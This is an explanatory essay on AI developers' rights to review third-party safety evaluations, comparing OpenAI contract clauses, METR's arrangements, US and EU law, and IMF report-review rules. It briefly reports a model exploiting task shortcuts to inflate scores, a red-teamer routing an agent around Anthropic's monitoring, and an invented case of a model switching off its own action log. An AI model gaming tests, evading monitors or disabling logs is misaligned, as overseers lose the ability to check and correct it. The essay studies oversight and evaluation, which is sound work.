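# Should AI developers get to review third-party safety evaluations before publication?

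## What is a right of prior review, and what could it change?

A right of prior review lets the subject of a report see it before publication. Auditors, inspectors and international organisations have long shown drafts to the companies or governments they assess, partly to catch mistakes and partly because they need access to records and people that the assessed party controls. In artificial intelligence (AI), third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a model or examine its developer's claims about its safety. They often send their findings to the developer, the company that built the model, before publishing them. Some developers are only allowed to comment, while others can remove passages or block the whole report. Developers say these rights protect trade secrets and help prevent errors. Critics worry that the public sees only what the developer is willing to accept.

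### What evaluators test, and why they need permission

Most of the argument concerns frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best available performance. A model can therefore stop counting as frontier AI without changing, because its rivals improve.

The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as a single test or measurement, and an assessment as a broader judgement based on test data, documents and interviews. OpenAI sorts the claims being tested into three groups: whether a model can do a given thing, whether its safeguards withstand attack, and how it compares with other models. Outside specialists also do work that may never be published. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments*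 (2025), a report from the large developers' industry body, describes experts who design tests for a developer's internal use.

A published evaluation result is usually a number that depends on a good deal of judgement. OpenAI cites a test of its GPT-5.4 model by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a stated reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks, and when METR discounted those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Scores also depend on the resources a model is given. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget in one cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of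 text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. So a developer may well have good reason to object to a score, and may know things about the model's proper set-up that the evaluator does not.

Anyone with an account can test a released model, though it may be unclear whether they need permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbor, a legal protection for people who test AI models in good faith. Before release, only the developer can supply the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company has given outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the reasoning a model writes before answering.

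Access of this kind changes what an evaluator can find. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators, who typically work with limited access, information and time, are less likely to miss a dangerous capability when they have deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a supporting case from March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting routed an agent's activity around the monitoring entirely. METR judged that some of the flaws it found would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

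None of this requires the developer to pay the evaluator. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model time from them. It still needs them to grant access to their models, and to do so again for each new one.

### Five rights, and the power to walk away

Developers commonly ask for a say over publication in return for giving evaluators access. The terms can differ between evaluations at the same company. In a survey of developers' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, listed publication arrangements ranging from free publication after release to keeping findings internal, and two developers each selected four of them. Some contracts give the developer a veto, as OpenAI's do for work on unreleased models.

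An invented finding makes it easier to see how much hangs on the exact right. Suppose an evaluator's draft contains this passage:

> In 12 of 200 test runs, the model switched off the log of its own actions by editing a settings file. The developer's monitoring system flagged 3 of the 12, which is too few for the model to work unsupervised inside the company.

| Right, from weakest to strongest | What the developer may do | What becomes of the invented finding |
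|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn what the report contains before the public does | All three sentences appear as drafted. The developer has had time to repair the monitor or prepare a press statement. |
| Accuracy check | Point out factual errors, while the author decides what to change | The developer shows that a storage fault, and not the model, stopped the log in two runs that the monitor had not flagged. The evaluator confirms this and prints "10 of 200" and "3 of the 10". The third sentence stands. |
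| Right of reply | Have its own response published with the report | The three sentences stand, and next to them the developer states that a repaired monitor now flags every such run. |
| Redaction right | Have specified non-public information removed | The words "by editing a settings file" disappear. If the contract defines non-public information broadly, the whole second sentence may go too. |
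| Approval right | Decide whether the report may appear at all | Nothing appears, or the passage appears after the evaluator has agreed to replace "too few" with "an area for improvement". |

This order is rough. A right of reply ranks above an accuracy check, even though it leaves the evaluator's text unchanged, because the developer alone decides what the reply contains. In an accuracy check, the evaluator can reject every correction the developer proposes.

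An accuracy check stays weak only as long as both sides can tell a fact from a judgement. In the invented case, the developer might call "too few" a factual error, arguing that other safeguards would have caught the runs the monitor missed. That could be a fair correction or an attempt to talk the evaluator out of its conclusion, and an outsider might not know which. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. This is hard because many conclusions in this field rest on judgements that are partly factual, such as which of GPT-5.4's successes counted as cheating.

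The effect of a right to redact depends largely on what the developer may remove. Charnock and colleagues favour a narrow right. They point to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. A developer could still use the "commercially sensitive" category to remove an embarrassing finding, such as that a monitor catches only 3 runs in 12, because competitors would like to know it too. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have the evaluator publish a redaction statement, which tells readers whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions. If the second sentence of the invented passage were removed, readers would at least learn that some of the evidence was missing.

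An approval right may have most of its effect without the developer ever using it. Both sides know that the developer can refuse approval, so they negotiate, and the resulting report can look like an ordinary one.

The power to withdraw from the exercise is not on the list, but it can have the same effect as a veto. It may be written into the agreement, as in the exit clause Charnock and colleagues describe, which lets the developer block the findings while the public still learns the purpose and dates of the engagement. They recognize that such a clause makes agreeing to an assessment less risky for the developer, and an assessment with an exit clause may be better than none. But adverse findings can go unpublished, and readers could even be reassured by the notice that an assessment took place.

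Where assessments happen at the developer's discretion, the developer also needs no contract clause to decline the next one, or to commission reviews mainly when it expects good results. Even an evaluator with full control over its text has to consider that possibility.

### Candor, accuracy and publication lag

Three international bodies have long shown their reports to the governments they assess, and their experience provides some evidence about what a right of prior review does. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviews the economies of its member countries and lends to those in difficulty, lets governments ask for changes to staff reports before publication. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, sends each country a draft of its evaluation and has a procedure for settling disputes over it. The United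 Nations human rights system examines states through expert committees, individual investigators and reviews by other states, and it often publishes the state's answer. All three need the cooperation of the governments they assess and return to them repeatedly, as AI evaluators do with developers.

Candor is how fully and plainly a published report states what its authors concluded. The most direct way to measure it is to compare the draft sent to the assessed party with the published text. If the drafts are unavailable, a count of the changes may still be available. Researchers can also ask the authors whether they held back. The IMF's *Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2005) drew on publication data, records of changes to published reports, ten country case studies, and a survey of mission chiefs, the officials who lead the IMF's work on a country. For the later *Transparency Policy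 Review*, IMF staff also questioned national authorities, the Executive Directors on the IMF's board, and journalists. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office has charted both the rate of deletions and the candor of mission chiefs across groups of countries.

Accuracy is the degree to which a report's checkable statements are true. One can measure it by counting the errors that the assessed party caught in the draft, or the corrections that the author had to issue after publication. For an AI evaluation, running it again is a stronger test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test often reveals subtle problems, such as scoring methods with unrecognised biases, although models vary from run to run and exact repetition may be impossible.

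Counting corrected errors probably overstates the benefit of prior review, because developers have more reason to look for some errors than for others. A draft might have ten mistakes, five that make the developer look worse than it deserves and five that make it look better. If the developer reports only the first five, the draft ends up with half as many errors, but all of them favor the developer. The bias might run the other way for measurements of raw ability, since a company may be pleased to have an outsider call its model powerful. A count of corrections is much more informative when someone also records which way each one moved the conclusion.

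Publication lag is the time between a report's completion and its publication. It depends on when the evaluator considers the report complete. If that is the day the report goes to the developer, the lag includes the whole comment period, but if it is after the last correction, the lag includes almost none of it. Delay matters more for AI than for most subjects. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A month of comments would hardly affect a report on a country's banking laws, but it could leave a model evaluation describing a product that the developer has since changed.

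### What the measurements miss

A change between draft and publication might repair an error, protect a real secret or blunt a criticism, and a count of changes doesn't distinguish between them. When the IMF's Executive Board discussed such changes in 2013, its members observed that reports on advanced economies were changed at a much higher rate than reports on other countries. The staff's analysis found little evidence of bias and only a few changes that broke the rules, even though the pattern looks like favouritism toward the powerful. Some Directors suggested that a country's analytical capacity might influence how many changes it requests. A large AI developer with a team of specialists could likewise send back more comments than a small one, many of them correct.

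A low count of changes can be just as misleading. Softening in advance means weakening a finding before anyone asks, because the author expects an objection. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example had written from the start that the monitor "did not flag every case". The developer would have no complaint, the published text would match the draft, and anyone comparing the two would rate the report as fully candid. An evaluator under no pressure would probably make zero changes, but so would one so used to pressure that it no longer writes anything the developer would contest. Surveys can detect some of this softening if authors notice their own caution and are willing to admit it.

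Evaluators may also soften findings for reasons other than prior review. Charnock and colleagues point out that they may do so because they depend on the developer for future work, have grown close to its staff, or fear legal trouble. These pressures would remain even if developers first saw the report on the day of publication. To isolate the effect of the review right, researchers could compare reports by similar authors under different rights, or reports from before and after a change in the rules.

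Outsiders often cannot tell which review rights applied to an AI evaluation. Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, and Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and third parties on how thoroughly they described the circumstances of the evaluation, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The average was 0.35 for the evaluator's access and resources, and 0.15 for what they call integrity, which covers how the evaluator was selected and who paid it.

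Blocked reports are even harder to study because there is no text to compare, and often there may be no public sign that a report existed. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models, including the developer's identity, to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the work by codename. This precaution is sensible, but if a developer stopped such a report, even the evaluator's other staff might not know. The IMF has less of this problem because its guidance describes a single set of rules for modifying and publishing every document that goes to its Executive Board (IMF, 2016), so it can count the reports that the board received but the public did not. Nobody keeps a comparable list of completed AI evaluations.

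## What do contracts and laws now let AI developers change?

Contracts between AI developers and evaluators are usually secret, but in November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative. The evaluator is the "Supplier" in two of them and the "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in the third, so they may well come from different contracts, and perhaps no single evaluator signed all three. They are still the clearest evidence of what a developer can legally stop.

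### Three clauses from OpenAI's contracts

The clause on research publications lets an evaluator use its "work product", roughly whatever it creates or discovers in doing the job, for research, academic publication and teaching. (Where OpenAI owns the work, it licenses this right back to the evaluator.) The use must be non-commercial and must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written consent. The evaluator must also submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing or disclosing it.

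These conditions all apply at once, so even a report that contains no secrets needs OpenAI's written approval. The excerpt lists no grounds for refusal and sets no deadline for a reply, though the full contract might include either. Under the excerpted terms, OpenAI has the right to approve the whole text and could block publication by not replying.

The same clause defines confidential information to include OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work product the evaluator created or discovered by using them. That covers almost everything an evaluator would want to report. For example, if a model switches off a log during a test, the record of that is an output, and the evaluator's count of such cases is work product. On a plain reading, so is the evaluator's opinion that the count is too high. The evaluator could presumably still describe test questions it wrote beforehand,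 but not what it learned from them.

OpenAI's definition of a non-public model covers all models, "including versions and snapshots thereof", that it has not released to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. The test date doesn't matter, so an evaluator who tests a model in March gains some freedom if OpenAI releases it in April. But evaluators often work with several versions, and some of these may never be released, such as those OpenAI supplies without the usual safeguards. Results from such a version stay confidential even after the public version launches, and they may be the most important ones for judging how dangerous the model could be, because safeguards can hide what it can do.

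OpenAI's general confidentiality clause is even broader. It makes the evaluator's work product confidential whether or not the model is public. It also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by this clause would need OpenAI's consent to publish the sentence that gives OpenAI its veto. The clause has the usual exemptions for information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had, or that it got from someone free to share it.

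The third excerpt is the most favourable to evaluators. Confidentiality ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, broadly, information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The excerpt has no procedure for deciding whether a particular finding is a trade secret. The two-year wait also means that most findings would concern models that no longer count as frontier AI by the time confidentiality ends.

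The third excerpt provides a quicker route. It lets an evaluator include information in a noncommercial research or academic publication if OpenAI has approved it in writing, or if it results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. In these excerpts, only the second condition gives evaluators real freedom to publish test results without asking OpenAI. Another exception covers information that the evaluator developed independently, but it applies only to work by people who never had access to OpenAI's proprietary information, and a small evaluator may have few such people with the right skills. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or a court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

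Suppose an evaluator tests several versions of a model in March, OpenAI releases one of them in April, and the evaluator wants to publish a noncommercial research paper in May. Its position depends on which wording it signed:

| What the paper draws on | "Supplier" wording | "Researcher" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the version released in April | Needs OpenAI's written approval | Free to publish |
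| Tests of an early snapshot, or of a version without safeguards, that OpenAI has not released | Confidential, and needs written approval | Needs written approval until two years have passed, or longer for a trade secret |
| Internal documents that OpenAI shared | Confidential, and needs written approval | Needs written approval until two years have passed, or longer for a trade secret |

The terms METR describes for its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 are closer to the "Researcher" wording. METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information (METR, 2026). That right may have covered a good deal, since METR had tested a "railfree" version of the model alongside the final one, read the model's raw reasoning, and received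 OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy. It points to reports published after such a review, including METR's on GPT-5 and one on o1 by the evaluator Apollo Research. These examples show that OpenAI does approve reports, but not how many it has refused or discouraged, if any.

Neither accuracy nor confidentiality obviously requires a veto. An accuracy check would be enough to catch mistakes. Confidentiality is harder, because a redaction right would protect most secrets, but a conclusion can itself reveal one. If an evaluator writes that a monitor fails whenever an agent splits its work across two sessions, deleting the technical details won't help much, because an attacker could act on that sentence alone. And if an evaluator publishes a secret by misjudging it, the developer can't make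 it secret again. METR accepts part of this argument, and finds it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks of intellectual property.

The review METR experienced in practice was milder than the contract it had signed allowed. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidentiality and intellectual property problems and would not judge conclusions about safety or risk. OpenAI's published clause does not limit the review in that way, so METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill to keep its conclusions outside the review. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

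### What METR, Apollo Research and others have disclosed

METR's terms with AI developers have varied widely. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. In August 2025, METR published its own detailed report on GPT-5, but OpenAI had to approve the text. METR noted at the time that this was not true of any other report on its website.

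In February 2026, METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that these companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report on all four. No company had the right to approve the public report. Each received a draft, explicitly as notice, a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to comments.

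However, each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. A company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. So a company that disliked METR's likely conclusions couldn't rewrite them, but it could remove evidence that only it had supplied, or drop out.

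METR called the pilot a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements, but the pilot did not replace them. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, a few months after OpenAI had taken part in the pilot without that right. The terms may have differed because the pilot assessed companies over a fixed period, while the June report assessed one model. Knowing the developer and the evaluator is therefore not enough to tell who controlled a report's text.

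Anthropic has also used an arrangement in which the developer writes the risk report and the evaluator reviews it. It gave METR an unredacted version of its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions, with an appendix on how it had conducted the review, and promised a further update if Anthropic's public text changed in a way that affected its opinions. This helps with one problem that redaction creates, because readers get the opinion of an outside organization that has seen the full report.

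Besides contracts, an evaluator's own policies can keep information private. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information. Staff may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks some element, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no developer is close to a certain capability, because these could reveal what METR has seen. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip. These precautions help METR keep developers' trust, but they also make the official report almost the only place where a finding about an unreleased model can come out, so any edit to the report matters more.

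Evaluators disagree about whose money to accept. METR refuses company funding and donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in the affected reports. It also publishes principles for working with companies, but the actual agreements are better evidence of what those companies have been willing to accept.

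Apollo Research thinks that evaluators should charge for their work, as auditors in older industries do. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price and refuses work where payment depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. OpenAI offers to compensate all its evaluators, in cash or in free use of its models, and likewise never makes payment depend on results. Evaluators who refuse payment have one less reason to please a developer, but they still need access, so the difference in independence between paid and unpaid evaluators may be smaller than it looks.

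Apollo's norms contain no rule on what a developer may review or change. They commit Apollo to refusing work that would misrepresent its results, which should give it grounds to reject an edit that distorts them. Apollo also redacts sensitive information itself. Every new project starts at Apollo's highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must justify doing so. Some gaps in evaluators' reports therefore come from the evaluators rather than the developer.

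OpenAI lists its work with two government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separately from its third-party assessments. Its contract excerpts therefore don't show what either body may publish or what a developer may ask it to remove.

Developers have not settled on a common standard either. In its August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum describes what its members do or are considering rather than setting rules. It expects evaluators to honour confidentiality agreements and control access to sensitive material, and it wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary". It also recommends repeated feedback between the developer and outside experts who review whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims. This is sensible because an outsider can easily misread a complicated system, but it means the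 developer hears the criticism and can start to answer it long before there is a draft.

The Forum lists independent judgement among the features of an effective assessment. It describes protocols for sharing findings while protecting commercially sensitive information as work still to be done. Its members have thus endorsed the idea that evaluators should reach their own conclusions, but have not agreed on when evaluators may publish them.

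### What developers must publish by law

Legislators in the United States have mostly regulated what developers publish themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. When one of these larger companies releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The bill defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

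The company does not have to publish an evaluator's report or reveal whether it had the power to change one. It could probably satisfy the rule on third parties in a few sentences. Giving an unreleased model to an evaluator does not trigger these duties, because the law's definition of deployment excludes access for testing.

California allows a developer to redact the documents it publishes under the state's law only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These grounds are much narrower than OpenAI's contractual definition of confidential information. A developer may not remove a result merely because it came from an unreleased model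 or looks bad.

But these limits apply only to the developer's own documents. The redaction rules don't give a developer the right to edit an evaluator's report, nor do they stop it from obtaining that right by contract. A company could comply fully with California's rules when it publishes a summary of an evaluation, while using a contract like OpenAI's to block publication of the evaluation itself.

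The law offers a partial safeguard by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that published a reassuring summary of a damning evaluation could break it, unless the summary was reasonable and made in good faith. The evaluator would be well placed to notice a misleading summary, but might have agreed not to speak about it. California also bars contracts that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities, but an outside evaluator could not safely rely on that protection because it is for employees.

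The public learns less about models that a company uses internally. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped this requirement before the bill became law.

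New York's law closely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended text takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeats California's provisions on third-party evaluators and redaction almost word for word. The developer makes the redactions, on the same grounds and with the same duty to explain them. It must publish a summary of how far evaluators were involved, but not their reports. New York requires slightly more of the developer's general safety framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the use of third parties. Earlier drafts included a third-party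 audit, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits it.

Illinois has kept the audit requirement in SB 315, under which large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A compulsory audit removes the developer's power to decline an assessment, which every voluntary arrangement preserves. How much the public learns will depend on how much of the auditors' work is published and who edits it first.

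The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, deals with outside evaluators more directly. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models commit to having qualified independent evaluators test those models. They are exempt if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

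The company then reports to the EU's AI Office and attaches any available evaluators' reports, in a way that leaves the evaluators, rather than the company, in control of publishing their findings. It attaches these reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and contracts like OpenAI's create such obligations. The public may see less than the AI Office does, because a signatory publishes only a summary of its own report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The signatory may also remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require anyone to publish an evaluator's full report.

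### Testing public models without permission

An evaluator who works only with a released model can avoid most of these contracts and publish the results without showing the developer a draft. The remaining obstacle is the developer's terms of service. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, draws on a review of seven leading developers' policies, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The developers' terms did not allow researchers to "jailbreak" ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (get around the model's safeguards), even to find out whether the model threatened national security. Researchers who did so risked losing their accounts or facing legal action, and companies had suspended some who reported flaws.

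A developer with that power can soften what people publish even without a right to review drafts. A researcher who needs the same account for their next project may decide not to run the test, or may leave out the part that involved breaking the rules.

The brief calls for developers to promise researchers a safe harbor and for policymakers to make this a priority. It argues that protection would bring in more evaluators, with more varied expertise and less dependence on developers. It points to software security, where researchers who look for flaws already benefit from companies' voluntary promises, established norms for reporting, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In July 2023 several AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but a year and a half later the brief described their follow-through as uneven.

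Existing legal protections for security researchers may not cover research into other AI harms. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should explicitly cover research into harms such as bias, discrimination and toxic output. Otherwise the law might protect someone who shows that a chatbot leaks private data but not someone who shows that it discriminates against job applicants. Geiger added that real examples of research stopped by legal fears would help the case. Such examples are hard to collect because abandoned tests leave little record, so it is difficult to say how much research the current terms prevent.

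A serious difficulty with safe harbors is that developers can't easily tell who is acting in good faith. A researcher checking whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent sends much the same messages as someone who wants to make one. Any workable safe harbor therefore needs conditions, such as requiring researchers to register in advance or keep dangerous outputs private, and each condition gives the developer back a little control.

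The timing of publication raises a similar problem. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that professional security testers have rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when, whereas the process for AI flaws was to write a paper and put it online. A developer can fairly expect some warning if a paper explains how to defeat its safeguards. But without a time limit, developers could use a duty to warn them to delay publication indefinitely.

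The EU Code sets such a limit for some evaluators. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate, legally or technically, against them for testing or for publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, among other rules. That procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in unusual cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk. OpenAI's published clauses contain no comparable deadline.

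The Code protects only evaluators whom a signatory has accepted, so a researcher who just opens an account is still subject to the ordinary terms of service. A general safe harbor would help that researcher, but it would not give evaluators access to models that the public can't yet use. To test those models, evaluators still have to accept the developer's terms.

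## What happens when countries can ask for changes to IMF reports?

The IMF's rules on what an assessed party may change are far more detailed than OpenAI's published contract clauses. The IMF reviews the economy of nearly every member country, usually once a year, in Article IV consultations, which its founding treaty requires. A government can ask for changes to the resulting report on only a few grounds, but it can refuse to let the IMF publish the report at all. The IMF has collected figures on how governments use both powers.

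### From the mission to the published report

A consultation begins when a team of IMF economists visits the country to discuss its economy and policies with officials, mostly from the finance ministry and the central bank. The IMF calls these officials "the authorities". The team then writes a staff report with its own assessment and advice. Other IMF departments comment on the report and management clears it before it goes to the Executive Board, whose Directors represent the member countries. The Board considers the report, usually at a meeting, and the IMF issues a press release summarising the Board's views. If the country consents, the IMF also publishes the staff report.

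The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) allows staff to show a country's authorities only a few parts of a report before it goes to the Board, and forbids staff from negotiating the report with them. The most important part is the account of the authorities' own views, which staff should show them to make sure it is right. Staff may also share some factual background material and the numerical results of the debt analysis, but not the commentary on those results. A finance minister can therefore check how the report describes the government's response to a criticism, but not the criticism itself. The minister should still know roughly what the report will say, because staff must raise all the major issues during their discussions with the authorities.

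The authorities can ask for changes to the rest of the text only after the report has gone to the Board. This timing makes it harder for staff to give in quietly, because the Directors already have the original, and for nearly every change the IMF approves they receive a memorandum with the altered pages marked up.

| Time | What the country may do | What the IMF does |
|---|---|---|
| While staff are writing | Check the account of its own views | Keeps its assessment and advice to itself |
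| Two business days before the Board considers the report | Ask for corrections and deletions, preferably by now | Sends the Board any approved additions to the country's stated views |
| End of the Board's consideration | Object to publication, ask for more time, or consent on condition that the IMF agrees to deletions | Otherwise assumes consent and publishes promptly |
| 7 days after that | Make its last requests for changes, in normal cases | Settles outstanding requests |
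| 14 days after | Object, or ask for more time again | Otherwise assumes consent |
| 28 days after | Object | Otherwise assumes consent, and considers no further requests for changes |

The deadlines for consent were introduced by reforms that came out of the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024). Before that, a country that asked for more time could take as long as it liked. Countries can still opt out of having their silence count as consent, and 27 had done so by 2024. The IMF can't publish reports on those countries without their explicit permission, but if a country hasn't decided after 14 days (or 28, if requests for changes are still open), the IMF announces that publicly.

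If a country objects to publishing a report, the IMF posts a notice on its website until the report appears, so the public can see that the government is blocking it. By contrast, a company could leave METR's 2026 pilot without the public hearing about it.

Countries that borrow from the IMF have less freedom to refuse publication. The Managing Director generally won't recommend a loan to the Board unless the country agrees to publish the report that goes with it. From 2014 to 2022, the IMF published 99% of its lending reports. The rate was already 96% before the IMF extended this policy to all its lending in 2013, so the change can't explain much of the high rate.

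Any country that disagrees with its report can also publish a statement alongside it. Several Executive Directors told the IMF that the public hardly notices these statements. That may be why governments care so much about how the report itself describes their views.

### Which changes the rules allow

The IMF separates corrections, which make a report accurate, from deletions, which keep harmful information from the public. Suppose a report on an invented country contains this passage:

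> Public debt is 64% of GDP. The government plans to devalue the currency by 15% in September. It postponed its pension reform because it feared losing the June election.

If debt is really 46% of GDP, staff can correct the figure. The devaluation plan would probably qualify for deletion, because traders who read about it in July would sell the currency before the government could act. The sentence about the election has to stay unless it is untrue, even if it embarrasses the government.

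| | Correction | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Typographical errors, data and factual mistakes, evident ambiguity, mischaracterised views of the authorities | Highly market-sensitive material, premature disclosure of the authorities' policy intentions |
| Who may ask | The country, any Executive Director, or IMF staff themselves | Normally the country, and occasionally another country that the text mentions |
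| Which version changes | The Board's and the public's | Only the public's |
| After the Board has considered the report | Stricter conditions apply, except for simple errors | The same conditions apply |

To qualify for deletion, market-sensitive material must be unknown to the public, relevant to markets in the near term, and specific enough to create a clear risk of a disruptive reaction. Policy intentions must also be unknown to the public, and they must consist of operational details whose early disclosure would seriously undermine the country's ability to carry them out. A general statement that a currency is overvalued would normally fail the tests for market-sensitive material, because the IMF doesn't usually regard staff's views and forecasts as specific enough.

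The IMF does not delete text from a report just because it is politically sensitive, even if the country objects only to the wording. The IMF considered relaxing this rule in its 2024 review and decided against it. Its staff argued that nobody could apply a standard such as "reasonable improvement" consistently, and that trying to apply one would let governments negotiate the text.

Under the rules on corrections, a government also can't have a forecast changed for being too gloomy, because forecasts count as the staff's opinion. Staff also can't replace figures with more recent ones, even if the newer figures existed before the report went to the Board. This must sometimes leave a report slightly out of date when it is published, but if such updates were allowed, a government could keep a report from being finalized by supplying new data every week.

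"Evident ambiguity" is the easiest of these grounds to stretch, and probably the hardest to apply to AI evaluations. The IMF requires that a statement have more than one plausible meaning, and that the correction not change its underlying meaning. But if a report calls bank supervision "inadequate", a government could argue that readers might think the whole system is failing, when staff meant only that there are too few inspectors. Revising the sentence to mention only the shortage of inspectors could prevent a misunderstanding or weaken a criticism, depending on what staff meant.

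Management can also approve removing confidential information that falls outside these categories if a government shared it on the understanding that the IMF would not disclose it. When it is unclear whether there was such an understanding, the IMF gives the government the benefit of the doubt. The 2024 review counted only three recent cases in which a report had inadvertently included confidential information that didn't fit the ordinary grounds for deletion, so this exception has not become a large loophole.

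The IMF also orders some deletions itself. Since 2022 it has removed certain results of its debt analysis from published reports, including its assessment of the near-term risk that a government will run into trouble with its debts. By May 2024 it had published about 150 assessments under this system, and its staff had seen no sign that the deleted results were market-sensitive, but they wanted more experience before drawing a conclusion. The IMF had meant the deletions to be temporary, but the 2026 rules keep them without much evidence that they are needed.

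The economists who wrote the report can't approve changes on their own. Each change must also be approved by a separate department, called Strategy, Policy, and Review. A country that disputes a decision can appeal to management, according to the IMF's *Transparency Policy Information Sheet for Country Authorities*. Between 2014 and 2022, only 25 of 11,502 requests reached management, which overruled the original rejection in five of them.

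### What the IMF's reviews found

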